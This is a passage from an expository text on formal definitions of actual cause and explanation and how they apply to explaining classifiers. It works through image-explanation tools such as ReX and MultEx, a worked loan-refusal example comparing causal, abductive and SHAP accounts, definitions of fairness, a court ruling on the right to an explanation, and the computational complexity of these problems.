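- **SC2.** At least one fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in the context. The rest of that cause may lie outside X = x.
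- **SC3.** [X ← x] φ holds in every context of the model.
- **SC4.** No proper subset of X = x meets SC1 to SC3.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with three arsonists and a forest that sometimes needs one match to burn and sometimes two. We can consider matches 1 and 2 as a pair.

| Context | Matches needed | Lit matches | Is the pair a sufficient cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | one | 1 and 2 | yes |
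| u2 | one | 1, 2 and 3 | yes |
| u3 | two | 1 and 3 | no, because match 2 is not lit |
| u4 | two | none | no, because there is no fire |

Imposing both matches burns down the forest in all four contexts, so SC3 holds. In u1, the pair is the actual cause. In u2, the actual cause is all three matches, but SC2 requires only part of an actual cause. The original example leaves out u4, but without it the pair would fail SC4, because imposing match 1 alone burns down the forest in the other three contexts, including u3, where arsonist 3 supplies the second match.

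An explanation is a sufficient cause relative to the contexts that the asker considers possible. Relative to a set K of contexts, X = x is an explanation of φ if:

- **EX1(a).** In every context in K where X = x and φ are true, some fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ.
- **EX1(b).** [X ← x] φ holds in every context in K.
- **EX2.** No proper subset of X = x meets EX1.
- **EX3.** X = x and φ are both true in some context in K.

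The main change is EX1(b). The 2005 definition required an explanation to be a weak cause wherever it was true, but did not require it to produce the outcome when imposed in other contexts. K may now include contexts where the outcome does not occur. The requirement that the asker not already know the explanation is now optional. Halpern and Pass call an explanation "nontrivial" if it is false in some context in K where the outcome occurs.

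The two definitions differ on the fire that needs both matches. An investigator who knows that the forest burned can infer both matches, so under the 2005 definition she had no explanation. Under the new one, each match is an explanation, though a trivial one. If she instead asks what burns down a forest like this, and considers all four combinations of matches possible, imposing match 1 does not guarantee a fire, because arsonist 2 may stay at home. The only explanation is then both matches. Halpern and Pearl had argued informally in 2005 that naming one arsonist would not satisfy an investigator.

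Under EX1(a), different facts can be the cause in different contexts. In an example from Halpern and Pass, someone knows that Suzy threw a rock at a bottle but not whether Billy did, or whose rock arrived first if both threw. Either throw would be enough to break the bottle. But a throw is not part of a cause if the other person's rock arrived first, so the explanation is that both threw.

### When pixels are independent

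*Explaining Image Classifiers* treats a classifier as a very shallow causal model. The pixels are endogenous variables, the context sets their values, and a single output variable O depends on them. No pixel affects any other, and every combination of pixel values occurs in some context.

Chockler and Halpern's first theorem shows that SC2 takes care of itself in models like this. It concerns a set of variables that meets four conditions:

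- setting some of the variables never changes the others;
- every combination of their values occurs in some context;
- the set includes every variable on which the outcome directly depends;
- some combination of their values prevents the outcome.

If X comes from this set, then X = x is a sufficient cause exactly when it meets SC1, SC3 and SC4.

A smallest change to the variables that prevents the outcome must change some variable in X, because SC3 guarantees the outcome as long as X = x holds. Since the variables are independent and the change is as small as possible, the facts it alters form an actual cause. One of the facts in X = x is therefore part of an actual cause, as SC2 requires.

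The argument fails without independence. Suppose B is a switch, A is a relay that copies B, and a light is on if either is on. Setting A = 1 guarantees that the light is on, so A = 1 meets SC3. But the actual cause is B = 1, because turning off B also turns off A, and so the light. The relay is not part of any cause, since turning it off leaves B and the light on.

The theorem characterizes a classifier's explanations without referring to causes. It assumes that the features are independent, K contains all possible inputs, and the classifier does not give every input the same output. Under these conditions, the explanations that are true of an input are the minimal sets of feature values that guarantee its output, which are also its abductive explanations over features. The actual causes under the 2015 test correspond to the minimal changes that flip the output. The causal and abductive definitions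 therefore always give the same explanations under these conditions, although they gave different answers about the robot's hand.

### Three voters and two coupled pixels

Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues applied Halpern's definition to classifiers in 2021, with a small change. EX1(a) requires a fact that is part of a cause, but they required a subset of the explanation that is itself a whole cause. Their condition implies Halpern's, but it is too strict.

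Suppose three people, A, B and C, can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and she needs only one vote to win. "A voted for her" should explain her victory, and under Halpern's definition it does, since A's vote guarantees the result. If A and C voted, the actual cause is their two votes together. Under the variant, A's vote does not qualify in that context because it is only part of the cause. If all three voted, the only whole cause is all three votes, so the variant's only explanation is that everyone voted for her.

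The same problem arises with images. A classifier may recognize a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Halpern's definition accepts each pair of features as an explanation, while the variant accepts only the three pairs together.

Chockler and Halpern use an example with two pixels to show what happens when pixels are not independent. Each pixel has a power switch, but pixel 1 forces pixel 2 off when it lights up. The classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit. With both switches on, pixel 1 is lit and pixel 2 is dark.

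Turning on either switch guarantees the label in every context, so each switch is a minimal sufficient set, but only switch 1 is a causal explanation. When both switches are on, pixel 2 is dark. If we hold it dark and turn off switch 1, no pixel is lit and the label changes. No similar argument works for switch 2, because pixel 1 stays lit whether switch 2 is on or off, so switch 2 fails EX1(a) in this context. The but-for test would miss switch 1 as well, because turning it off lets pixel 2 light up, which keeps the label the same.

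Chockler and Halpern doubted that the pixels of real photographs are independent, because where one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reply that this is only a correlation in the data, since painting over the ear leaves the eye's pixels unchanged. That seems right for questions about the classifier, since anyone can edit an image file one pixel at a time. The argument does not settle questions about the scene or the hardware that produced the image, where changing one thing can change another.

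### Necessity and sufficiency as two numbers

Few small sets of pixels guarantee a label in every possible image. Halpern therefore graded partial explanations, as in 2005, but with two numbers. X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) if:

- among the contexts in K where X = x and φ are true, the probability that some fact in X = x is part of an actual cause is at least α;
- the probability that [X ← x] φ holds in a context from K is at least β;
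- no proper subset of X = x reaches both numbers;
- X = x and φ are both true in some context in K.

The first number, α, measures necessity and resembles the 2005 measure of goodness. The second, β, measures sufficiency. If the features are statistically independent, β is the probability that Koriche and Bounia use to score a set of features for one applicant.

In Bertossi's circuit, the output is 1 if x1 = 1 and either x2 = 1 or both x3 and x4 are 1. With all 16 inputs equally likely, β is 7/8 for x2 = 0 and 3/4 for x4 = 0, as before. The new measure is α. When x2 = 0, seven combinations of the other features give output 0. In six of them, x2 = 0 is part of a minimal change, so α = 6/7. The exception is the input 0,0,1,1, where changing x1 alone flips the output. For x4 = 0, α = 2/3. The full explanation {x2 = 0, x4 = 0} has α = β = 1.

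The theorem about SC2 has no counterpart for partial explanations, because a high β doesn't ensure a high α. Chockler and Halpern show this with an example they admit is contrived. In a version with eleven pixels, the label depends on how many of the last ten are 0. If the first pixel is 0, the label is 0 when that number is even. If the first pixel is 1, the label is 0 when that number is even and not zero. Suppose the number is even in 90% of images. Setting the first pixel to 0 then gives the label 0 with probability 0.9. But the first pixel makes a difference only when all the others are 1. If all 512 even patterns are equally likely, α is 1/512.

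### Why is there no tumour?

A doctor may want to know why a classifier labelled a brain scan "no tumour", but an absence is harder to explain than a presence because no part of the scan shows it. The definition applies without change, though useless explanations can satisfy it when the condition is rare.

Suppose tumours appear as bright patches at one of four sites in the brain, A to D, most often at A, and the classifier outputs "tumour" if any site is bright. Consider the explanation "site D is clear". Making site D bright would change the label of any healthy scan, so this fact is a cause in every healthy scan and α = 1. The value of β depends on whose scans K contains. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare a general population, in which one person in 1,000 has a tumour, with patients with a suspected tumour, of whom 40% have one.

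| Sites imposed as clear | β, general population | β, suspected patients |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.999025 | 0.61 |
| A | 0.999625 | 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.999875 | 0.95 |
| A, B and C | 0.999975 | 0.99 |
| A, B, C and D | 1 | 1 |

In the general population, a clear patch at the least likely site seems an almost perfect explanation only because nearly everyone is healthy. Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. With those probabilities, an explanation in the table must include clear patches at sites A, B and C to meet a threshold of β = 0.99.

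A lower threshold makes the answer shorter. With β = 0.8, the answer includes only site A, much as a radiologist might point to the most suspicious region and say why it isn't a tumour. Restricting K to images in which every unsuspicious region is a neutral colour has a similar effect. Whoever chooses the population and the threshold therefore decides how much the doctor is told, and should state both choices.

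Knowledge about tumours can simplify the task. If no tumour is smaller than a certain size, a net of dark patches with gaps smaller than that size rules out a tumour anywhere in the scan. This works for scans on which tumours appear light, but not for explaining why a photograph contains no cat, since cats come in many colours. In 2024, Chockler and Halpern knew of no tool that could explain absences. Existing tools start by ranking pixels by importance, and there is no obvious ranking for "no tumour".

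### Ranking pixels by responsibility

Finding exact explanations is intractable for large images, so Chockler and colleagues built a tool called ReX that approximates them. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier, only the labels it gives to altered images. ReX works in two stages:

1. It divides the image into four random rectangles and tries all 15 ways of leaving at least one visible. From the labels, it calculates each rectangle's responsibility as Bertossi does for features, except that changing a rectangle means masking it. It subdivides the rectangles that matter and repeats this until they contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four score the same. It does all of this 20 times from different starting divisions and averages the results.
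2. It sorts the pixels by responsibility and adds them to a masked image, starting at the top, until the original label returns.

The number of labels ReX needs from the classifier grows only linearly with the number of pixels. The pixels it returns are always enough to get the label, but they may not be a minimal set.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other tools on three networks and four sets of images. For one set, "Photobombing", they added black patches to photographs without changing the label. Most of the other tools produce only a ranking, so they applied ReX's second stage to all of them. The table gives the average share of the image that each tool's explanations contained, for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection.

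| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX found the smallest explanations in every combination of network and image set. It is designed to find small explanations, so this comparison favours it, but it did well on other measures too. With ResNet50, about 97% of its explanation lay outside the black patches on average, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. On the ECSSD images, which come with human outlines of the main object, explanations from Grad-CAM and LIME stayed inside the outline slightly more often than those from ReX. ReX took about 6 seconds per image, while Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers, took about 4.

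The exact methods for abductive explanations kept more than half the pixels of much smaller images. Much of the difference from ReX comes from how each approach defines "sufficient". An abductive explanation must guarantee the label for every permitted value of the other pixels, while ReX tests only the case in which all the others are masked. Chockler and colleagues show that ReX looks for an actual cause in Halpern's sense. Starting from a fully masked image, it seeks a minimal set of pixels whose unmasking restores the label.

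Revealing more of the original image can undo such an explanation. In the earlier example, the output is "a and (not b or c)", all three inputs are 1, and the masking value is 0. Showing a alone gives 1, so {a} passes ReX's test. If we also reveal b, the output falls to 0. The abductive explanation is {a, c}. Real networks can behave similarly, since ResNet50 is sometimes more confident about part of an image than about the whole. Chockler and colleagues defend the single test by arguing that requiring an explanation to be sufficient for all values of the other pixels gives less intuitive results for images. That may be so, but ReX's answer does not guarantee that the output will stay the same when the other pixels change.

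The label can also return with very little confidence, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) points out. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) therefore adds a minimum confidence. It also introduces complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary for the label. If all three voters chose the winner, one vote is a sufficient explanation, while a complete explanation contains all three. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses explanations from this family to create altered medical images.

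### Several explanations for one image

An image can have a huge number of explanations. Suppose a classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green. An all-green image with 10 pixels has 252 minimal sufficient sets, one for each choice of five pixels, and no classifier can give a 10-pixel image more.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a tool called MultEx that searches for several explanations. It starts with a map of responsibility like ReX's, places a circular "searchlight" at random, and gives the classifier only the pixels inside. If the label is right, MultEx removes unnecessary pixels. If not, it widens the circle and then moves it towards areas of higher responsibility. Finally, it selects as many explanations as it can that overlap no more than the user allows.

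A comparison of MultEx with an earlier tool, SAG, used ResNet50 and 3,923 ImageNet photographs, and allowed no overlap between explanations. When each explanation had to retain at least 90% of the original confidence, MultEx found more than one for 48% of the photographs and SAG for 30%. MultEx's explanations were also smaller, averaging about 8% of the image compared with 14% for SAG, but it took 15 seconds per image and SAG took 10. Without the confidence requirement, MultEx found more than one explanation for 92% of the photographs.

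A tool that returns only one explanation can make a classifier look more reliable than it is. ResNet50 labelled one photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEx found three separate explanations for the label. Two included part of the racket. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, which the network also labelled "racket", with slightly higher confidence than either of the others.

### Causes without equations

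All these definitions require structural equations. In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), Halpern and Pass keep the idea behind the 2015 test but drop the equations. In their version, A is a cause of B if:

- A and B are both true;
- there is a true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false;
- no logically weaker statement than A would do the same job.

For Suzy's throw, C is "Billy's rock did not hit the bottle". The definition requires only a way to decide what would be true if something else were true, such as a ranking of possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one. Halpern and Pass prove that, in a causal model, this definition gives the same causes as the 2015 test if C must be a list of facts joined by "and". They define explanation similarly and prove a matching result for the 2016 conditions.

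The statement C can also isolate one route by which a cause acts. For example, an applicant's gender might affect a loan decision both through salary and through the lender's view of the applicant's reliability. If C fixes that view, the test measures only the effect through salary.

The new version can handle causes that concern someone's beliefs or contain "or", which the earlier definitions exclude. Halpern and Pearl had found no good way to compare statements joined by "or" when checking for superfluous parts, but the new version compares them by logical weakness. C still needs strict limits, because with no limits on "or", every true statement would be a cause of every outcome. For example, "Suzy's rock missed or Billy's did" is true because Billy's missed. If we allow it as C, we may suppose that both missed, and Billy's throw becomes a cause of the broken bottle.

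The definition also permits reasoning backwards from an event to its background conditions. If Suzy and Billy always throw together, the closest world in which Billy does not throw may be one in which neither does. In that case the bottle survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. Such reasoning can be excluded by including the actual background conditions in C.

Halpern and Pass also describe a case where the two approaches give different answers. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 test, his running away is a cause, because some code he could have entered would have prevented the explosion. If C may not contain "or", the answer under the new definition depends on what he would have entered had he stayed, so running away was not a cause unless he knew the code. For a one-digit code, Halpern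 and Pass prefer the 2015 test's answer.

A pixel with millions of possible colours is in a similar position to Bob. Under the 2015 test, its colour is a cause of the label if even one other colour would change the label, however unlikely that colour is in a photograph.

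## A refused loan: where the definitions disagree

The causal and abductive definitions agree about classifiers with independent features, but they can disagree when the model includes how the system reached its decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that checks credit only for men and refuses everyone else outright. The bank refuses a loan to Alice, a woman with bad credit. Most people would say it refused her because of her sex, since it never looked at her credit.

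The bank's procedure has three equations:

- check = 1 if the applicant is a man; otherwise check = 0
- failed = 1 if check = 1 and the applicant has bad credit; otherwise failed = 0
- loan = 1 if the applicant is a man and failed = 0; otherwise loan = 0

| Applicant | Check | Failed | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, good credit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| man, bad credit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| woman, good credit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
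| woman, bad credit (Alice) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Urbaniak and colleagues apply the but-for test and the 2015 test to Alice. We can use the same equations to apply the other definitions to her case.

### Her sex or her credit?

If Alice were a man, the bank would check her credit, find it bad, and still refuse the loan. If she had good credit, the bank would refuse her without checking it. So neither her sex nor her credit caused the refusal under the but-for test. Changing both would get her the loan, but calling the pair the cause treats her sex and her credit alike.

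The 2015 test lets us hold actual facts fixed, including the fact that Alice did not fail a check. If we hold failed at 0 and make her a man, she gets the loan, so her sex is an actual cause. Her credit is not part of any cause, because no change to the other variables produces a loan as long as she is a woman.

The 2005 test gives the same result. The loan depends on Alice's credit only under a contingency in which she is a man. AC2(b) requires that the loan must still be refused under that contingency when failed is held at its actual value of 0, but a man with bad credit then gets the loan, so her credit fails the test. Billy's throw fails for the same reason, since his rock never hit the bottle.

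The table does not include a man with bad credit who has not failed a check, but an intervention can produce such a case. If a clerk mislaid the failed result, the bank would approve him, and the causal test requires only that this prediction be right.

For Bob, a man with bad credit, the same equations give the opposite verdict. He would have got the loan with good credit, but not if he had only been a woman. Holding the variable failed at 1 rules out a loan for either sex, so his credit caused the refusal and his sex did not.

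The 2016 definition uses two scores, α for necessity and β for sufficiency. If the four types of applicant are equally likely, sex scores (1, 1), because being a woman is a cause of refusal for both types of women, and making any applicant a woman leads to refusal. Bad credit scores (0.5, 1). Imposing it on any applicant also leads to refusal, but of the two types of applicant who have it, it is a cause only for the man. If we consider only women, because Alice's form gives her sex, the α for bad credit drops to 0.

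If Alice knows both the bank's rules and what she wrote on the form, EX4 leaves her without an explanation under the 2005 definition. The 2016 definition makes EX4 optional, so it suits refused applicants much better.

Abduction over features uses only the form and the decision. Being a woman is enough to guarantee refusal, and so is having bad credit. Alice's refusal therefore has two abductive explanations, {woman} and {bad credit}, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

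We can also write the bank's procedure as a logic program:

- the bank refuses ← the applicant is a woman
- the bank refuses ← the applicant failed the check
- the applicant failed the check ← the bank checked the applicant, who has bad credit
- the bank checked the applicant ← the applicant is a man

Working backwards through these rules, we get two explanations, {woman} and {man, bad credit}. Only {woman} is true of Alice, so this answer agrees with the causal one. But we get this answer only by deriving the refusal step by step. Poole's definition uses entailment, so {bad credit} is an explanation by itself, just as a stamp explained a letter's arrival whichever van carried it.

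### Removing the failed check from the model

Leaving out the intermediate steps shows how much depends on them. If the only variables are sex, credit and the loan, the bank's procedure becomes one equation, in which loan = 1 if the applicant is a man with good credit.

| Definition | With the failed check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no single cause | no single cause |
| 2005 test | sex | sex; credit |
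| 2015 test | sex | sex and credit together |
| 2016 scores (α, β) | sex (1, 1); credit (0.5, 1) | sex (1, 1); credit (1, 1) |
| Abduction over features | {woman}; {bad credit} | {woman}; {bad credit} |

If the causal model omits the failed check, Alice's refusal has the same structure as the fire that either match can start, and the 2016 definition gives the same two explanations as abduction over features. The models with and without the check predict the same decision for every applicant. They differ only in whether they include the fact that the bank never looked at Alice's credit.

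### SHAP scores

Many practitioners would use SHAP instead of either kind of definition. SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. To compute a feature's share, it reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction when that feature is revealed.

The bank refuses three of the four equally likely types of applicant, so the average chance of refusal is 3/4. Learning that Alice is a woman raises this to 1, and then learning her credit adds nothing. If her credit is learned first, it raises the chance to 1 and her sex adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature (1/4 + 0)/2 = 1/8.

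Urbaniak and colleagues calculate SHAP scores for a version of the bank that involves chance. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone else. Men who pass the check always get the loan, and 5% of men who fail get it anyway. The bank refuses 10% of women who pass and all women who fail.

| What we know about the applicant | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.719 |
| woman | 0.910 |
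| bad credit | 0.978 |
| woman with bad credit | 1 |

Alice's sex raises the chance by 0.191 if we learn it first and by 0.023 if we learn it second, so its score is 0.107. Her credit raises it by 0.259 or 0.090, which gives a score of 0.174. SHAP therefore ranks her credit above her sex.

A probabilistic but-for test gives the same ranking. Making Alice a man would get her the loan with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and giving her good credit would get it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Her credit deserves some weight, since there is a 20% chance that the bank checked it, but neither calculation takes into account whether the bank actually did.

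For Bob, SHAP gives credit a score of 0.343 and sex a score of −0.107. Urbaniak and colleagues object that sex has a score of the same size for both applicants, although it mattered much more for Alice. The objection is a little harsh because they ignore the signs, which correctly show that being a woman raised Alice's chance of refusal and being a man lowered Bob's.

Adding the failed check as a third feature does not fix the ranking. A causal version of SHAP assigns 0.176 to Alice's credit, 0.097 to her sex and 0.007 to the failed check. It assigns no scores for Bob, because the calculation requires the chance of a loan for someone who has good credit but failed the check, and no such applicant exists.

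Scores of this kind can still account for the path if they start from what happened to the individual. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) replace some of a person's values with those of a random member of the population, let the rest of the model respond, and see how the outcome changes. They also want more unusual causes to score higher, since people tend to prefer such causes in explanations.

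For Alice and the original bank, their method gives sex and credit a score of 1/8 each, as SHAP does, when these are the only explanatory variables. If we add the failed check as a third variable, replacing only her sex never gets her the loan, because as a man she would fail the check. Replacing her sex along with her credit, the failed check or both gets her the loan a quarter of the time, whenever the random applicant is a man with good credit. Replacements that leave her sex unchanged never get her the loan.

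If we replace the three variables one at a time, sex makes the difference in four of the six possible orders, those where it does not come first. Credit makes the difference only when it comes second, right after sex, and the same is true of the failed check. The scores are therefore 4/6 × 1/4 = 1/6 for sex and 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24 for each of the others.

### Who chooses the variables?

Critics may say that if one extra variable can change the answer, a causal explanation reflects the modeller's choices more than the bank's conduct. A second, hypothetical bank checks credit first and refuses everyone with bad credit. It then checks the sex of the remaining applicants and refuses the women. It makes the same four decisions as the first bank.

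A model of the second bank has a variable for failing the sex check, which is 0 for Alice because the bank refused her before it looked at her sex. If we hold this variable at 0 and give her good credit, she gets the loan, so in this model her credit is the cause and her sex is not. Abduction over features and ordinary SHAP must give the same answers for both banks if they use only the form and the decision, which are the same at both.

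I think the causal verdicts are right in both cases, but a bank could exploit them. The first bank could reorder its program without changing any decision, then truthfully report that sex no longer causes the refusal of any woman with bad credit. Sex would still cause the refusal of every woman with good credit, so an auditor would have to look beyond Alice's case.

The first bank could also keep its program and describe it with the second bank's variables. That description would predict all four decisions correctly, but the bank's software has no sex check that follows a credit check. Nobody could intervene on this imaginary step, and the program's logs would show that the bank never retrieved Alice's credit record.

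Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accepted that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but held that once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct. In their example of a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer might blame the road's design, a sociologist the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. All three answers are reasonable, and each calls for different variables. But a lawyer who blames faulty brakes has to be able to justify the model in court, and the other side has to know what counts as a legitimate objection to it.

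In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), Halpern proved that adding variables to a causal model can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, even if every addition preserves the relations among the existing variables. Under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, a new variable can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but later additions cannot make it a cause again.

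Assumptions about normality need a defence too. As Halpern and Hitchcock pointed out, "normal" can refer to statistics, social convention or moral obligation. At Alice's bank, refusing women is statistically normal but morally abnormal.

In ordinary software, the code fixes the order of the steps, which limits the modeller's freedom. A trained neural network limits it less, because its intermediate values have no labels such as "failed the check". Someone has to establish what those values represent before using them in an explanation.

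### Explanations to act on

In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), the philosopher Sander Beckers chooses between definitions by asking what people will do with an explanation. He describes a lender that approves a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings is more than 225,000. Savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. People with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box, so everyone with a box gets a loan. A classifier could learn this pattern, but advising an applicant to take out a box would be absurd.

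A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee the outcome. Someone with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, and so gets the loan with a total of 250,000. If the lender tells them that their income and deposit are enough, they may spend 20,000 of their savings, which lowers their total to 150,000, and the lender then refuses them. Beckers therefore requires a sufficient explanation to state which other variables people must leave alone, in this case savings.

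A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different outcome. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a total of 200,000. If savings stay fixed, the applicant needs an income of just over 100,000 to get the loan. If savings rise with income, just over 85,000 is enough, because each extra unit of income adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total. Here too, the explanation has to state whether savings rise with income. It may also hold some variables at their actual values, as the 2015 test does.

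Beckers places actual causes between sufficient and counterfactual explanations. A fact, as opposed to a given alternative, is an actual cause if it belongs to a sufficient explanation with no superfluous parts and replacing it with the alternative would make that explanation worse. Every counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause, but an actual cause need not be part of a counterfactual explanation.

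For example, an applicant who earns 250,000 and has savings of 125,000 would still get the loan at any other income, so income is not a counterfactual explanation of the approval. But an income of 250,000 is enough without any savings, while 200,000 is not, so earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause of the approval. Knowing this is useful to someone considering taking a lower-paid job and spending their savings.

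A sufficient explanation may also contain no actual cause. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which save the building. The fire and working sprinklers together guarantee that the building survives. But without a fire, the building would survive whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire is not a cause of its survival.

Under Beckers's definition, Alice's sex explains her refusal. Being a woman guarantees refusal by itself, and being a man does not. Bad credit also guarantees refusal, but men with bad credit are refused because they fail a check, while women are refused without failing one. Beckers requires a sufficient explanation to determine the intermediate steps through which it affects the outcome, and bad credit alone does not determine whether the applicant fails a check.

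If none of a classifier's input features affects another, the different notions of sufficiency are equivalent, and so are the different notions of cause. Work on classifiers often assumes that this condition holds, but Beckers says it rarely does for the people and circumstances that the features describe.

### When changing a protected feature makes no difference

The choice of definition also affects what counts as discrimination. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) calls a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex, would change it. The bank would still have refused Alice if she were a man, so its decision is unbiased by this definition, even though it turned her away for being a woman.

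Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, detect bias using abductive explanations over features, which they call sufficient reasons. A decision is biased if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. If only some do, the decision is unbiased, but the classifier must make a biased decision about someone else. Alice's refusal has one sufficient reason that includes sex and one that does not, so it is unbiased, but the bank's classifier is still biased because it would refuse a woman with good credit.

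Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason, so they would not say that the bank refused Alice because of her sex. They would accept that the bank would have refused her even if she were a man, because she has bad credit. This is true, and the bank could use it to defend its decision.

Beckers defines fairness in terms of actual causes. The user specifies a protected feature and the paths along which its influence would be unfair. A model is fair if there is no context in which the protected feature is an actual cause of the outcome through a network made up entirely of unfair paths.

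Beckers illustrates the definition with a firm where two people screen job applicants. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who is not. The firm hires only applicants whom neither rejects, so it hires nobody. Changing an applicant's religion never changes the decision, so the firm passes the usual test of counterfactual fairness. It also passes Darwiche and Hirth's test, under which a classifier that rejects everyone cannot make a biased decision.

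The firm is unfair by Beckers's definition because a religious applicant's religion caused the rejection through Billy, although Cindy would have rejected the same person for not being religious. If the firm dismissed Billy, it would start hiring religious applicants, so the causal verdict identifies something the firm could correct, even if one could argue that religion put nobody at a disadvantage. Alice's bank, by contrast, would still refuse her if it began to check women's credit, so a court deciding how much money she lost through discrimination might still want the but-for test.

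### The duty to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer only that it gave certain data equal weight, and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. Even a detailed list of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough to meet the duty. The CJEU thought it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, which a minimal change does. But Alice's minimal change is to be a man with good credit, which doesn't reveal that the bank never looked at her credit. Abduction over features doesn't reveal this either, since it lists bad credit as a full explanation. The causal definitions identify the data that the bank actually used against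 her, if the causal model includes the failed check, and a short proof tree built from the bank's rules would also show the procedure. None of these definitions guarantees that the customer will understand the answer. The choice between them still matters to Alice, because if the explanation is "bad credit", she might spend years repairing her credit, only for the bank to refuse her again.

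## A house-price model: computing causal explanations at scale

The model of Alice's bank has only five variables, so we could test every candidate cause by hand. Software used by a real lender or property valuer may have hundreds. A causal definition can help their customers only if a program can apply it to a system that large.

### Searching for facts to hold fixed

Under the 2015 test, Alice's sex is a cause if changing it gets her the loan while we hold some set of other variables at their actual values. The original bank's model has three variables besides her sex and the loan: her credit, the check and the failed check. They form 2³ = 8 possible sets, and the six that include the check or the failed check work. A program that tries the sets one by one needs to find only one of these six, so it will soon finish.

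Ruling out her credit takes longer, because the program has to try all eight sets to find that none gets her the loan. Each additional variable doubles the number of sets, so with 30 other variables there are about 1.07 billion. The 2005 test has even more possibilities to check, because a contingency may also set variables to values other than their actual ones. If each of 30 two-valued variables can be left free or set to 0 or 1, there are 3³⁰ contingencies, or about 206 trillion, and AC2(b) requires further checks for each one that meets AC2(a).

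A better program can often avoid much of this work, but probably not in every case. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2002) lists how hard each problem is under the 2001 test.

| Question | Two-valued variables | Variables with more values |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a weak cause, or an actual cause? | NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Is this an explanation? | Dᴾ | D₂ᴾ |
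| Is this a partial explanation? | P∥(NP) | P∥(Σ₂ᴾ) |
| What is its goodness? | FP∥(NP) | FP∥(Σ₂ᴾ) |

Each problem is among the hardest in its class. The classes mean roughly the following:

- **NP:** a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes, but finding the proof may take an exponential search.
- **Σ₂ᴾ:** even checking a proof takes a hard search.
- **Dᴾ:** the answer is yes only if one NP search succeeds and another fails.
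- **D₂ᴾ:** the answer is yes only if one Σ₂ᴾ search succeeds and another fails.
- **P∥(NP) and P∥(Σ₂ᴾ):** a program could answer quickly if someone answered one batch of questions from the class in brackets for it.
- **FP∥(NP) and FP∥(Σ₂ᴾ):** the same, except that the answer is a number instead of yes or no.

These classes follow from the definitions. To recognize an explanation, a program must find a suitable contingency in every context where the candidate is true (EX2) and show that smaller sets of facts fail (EX3), so it needs one search to succeed and another to find nothing. To calculate goodness, it can check all the contexts in one batch and then add up their probabilities. Finding an explanation is harder than recognizing one, as the comparison with abduction showed.

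These results assume that the input lists every context the asker considers possible. With 30 independent two-valued exogenous variables, that list could have a billion entries. We could replace the list with a short rule for identifying possible contexts, but Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved that this puts recognizing an explanation in a harder complexity class.

### Models with a simple shape

Many models are easier to analyze than the worst case. A program can first remove variables that have no path to the outcome, such as Victoria's sneeze, which cannot affect her tan. Eiter and Lukasiewicz show that finding these variables takes time proportional to the size of the model.

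They also found the first explicit classes of models for which a program can compute causes, explanations and partial explanations in polynomial time, under suitable restrictions. In one class, the arrows between the endogenous variables form a tree, and in another, the variables form a chain of layers. An early layer can affect the outcome only through the later ones, so a program can work through the model one layer at a time. The layered class suits Finzi and Lukasiewicz's robots, whose models have many variables but divide naturally into time steps.

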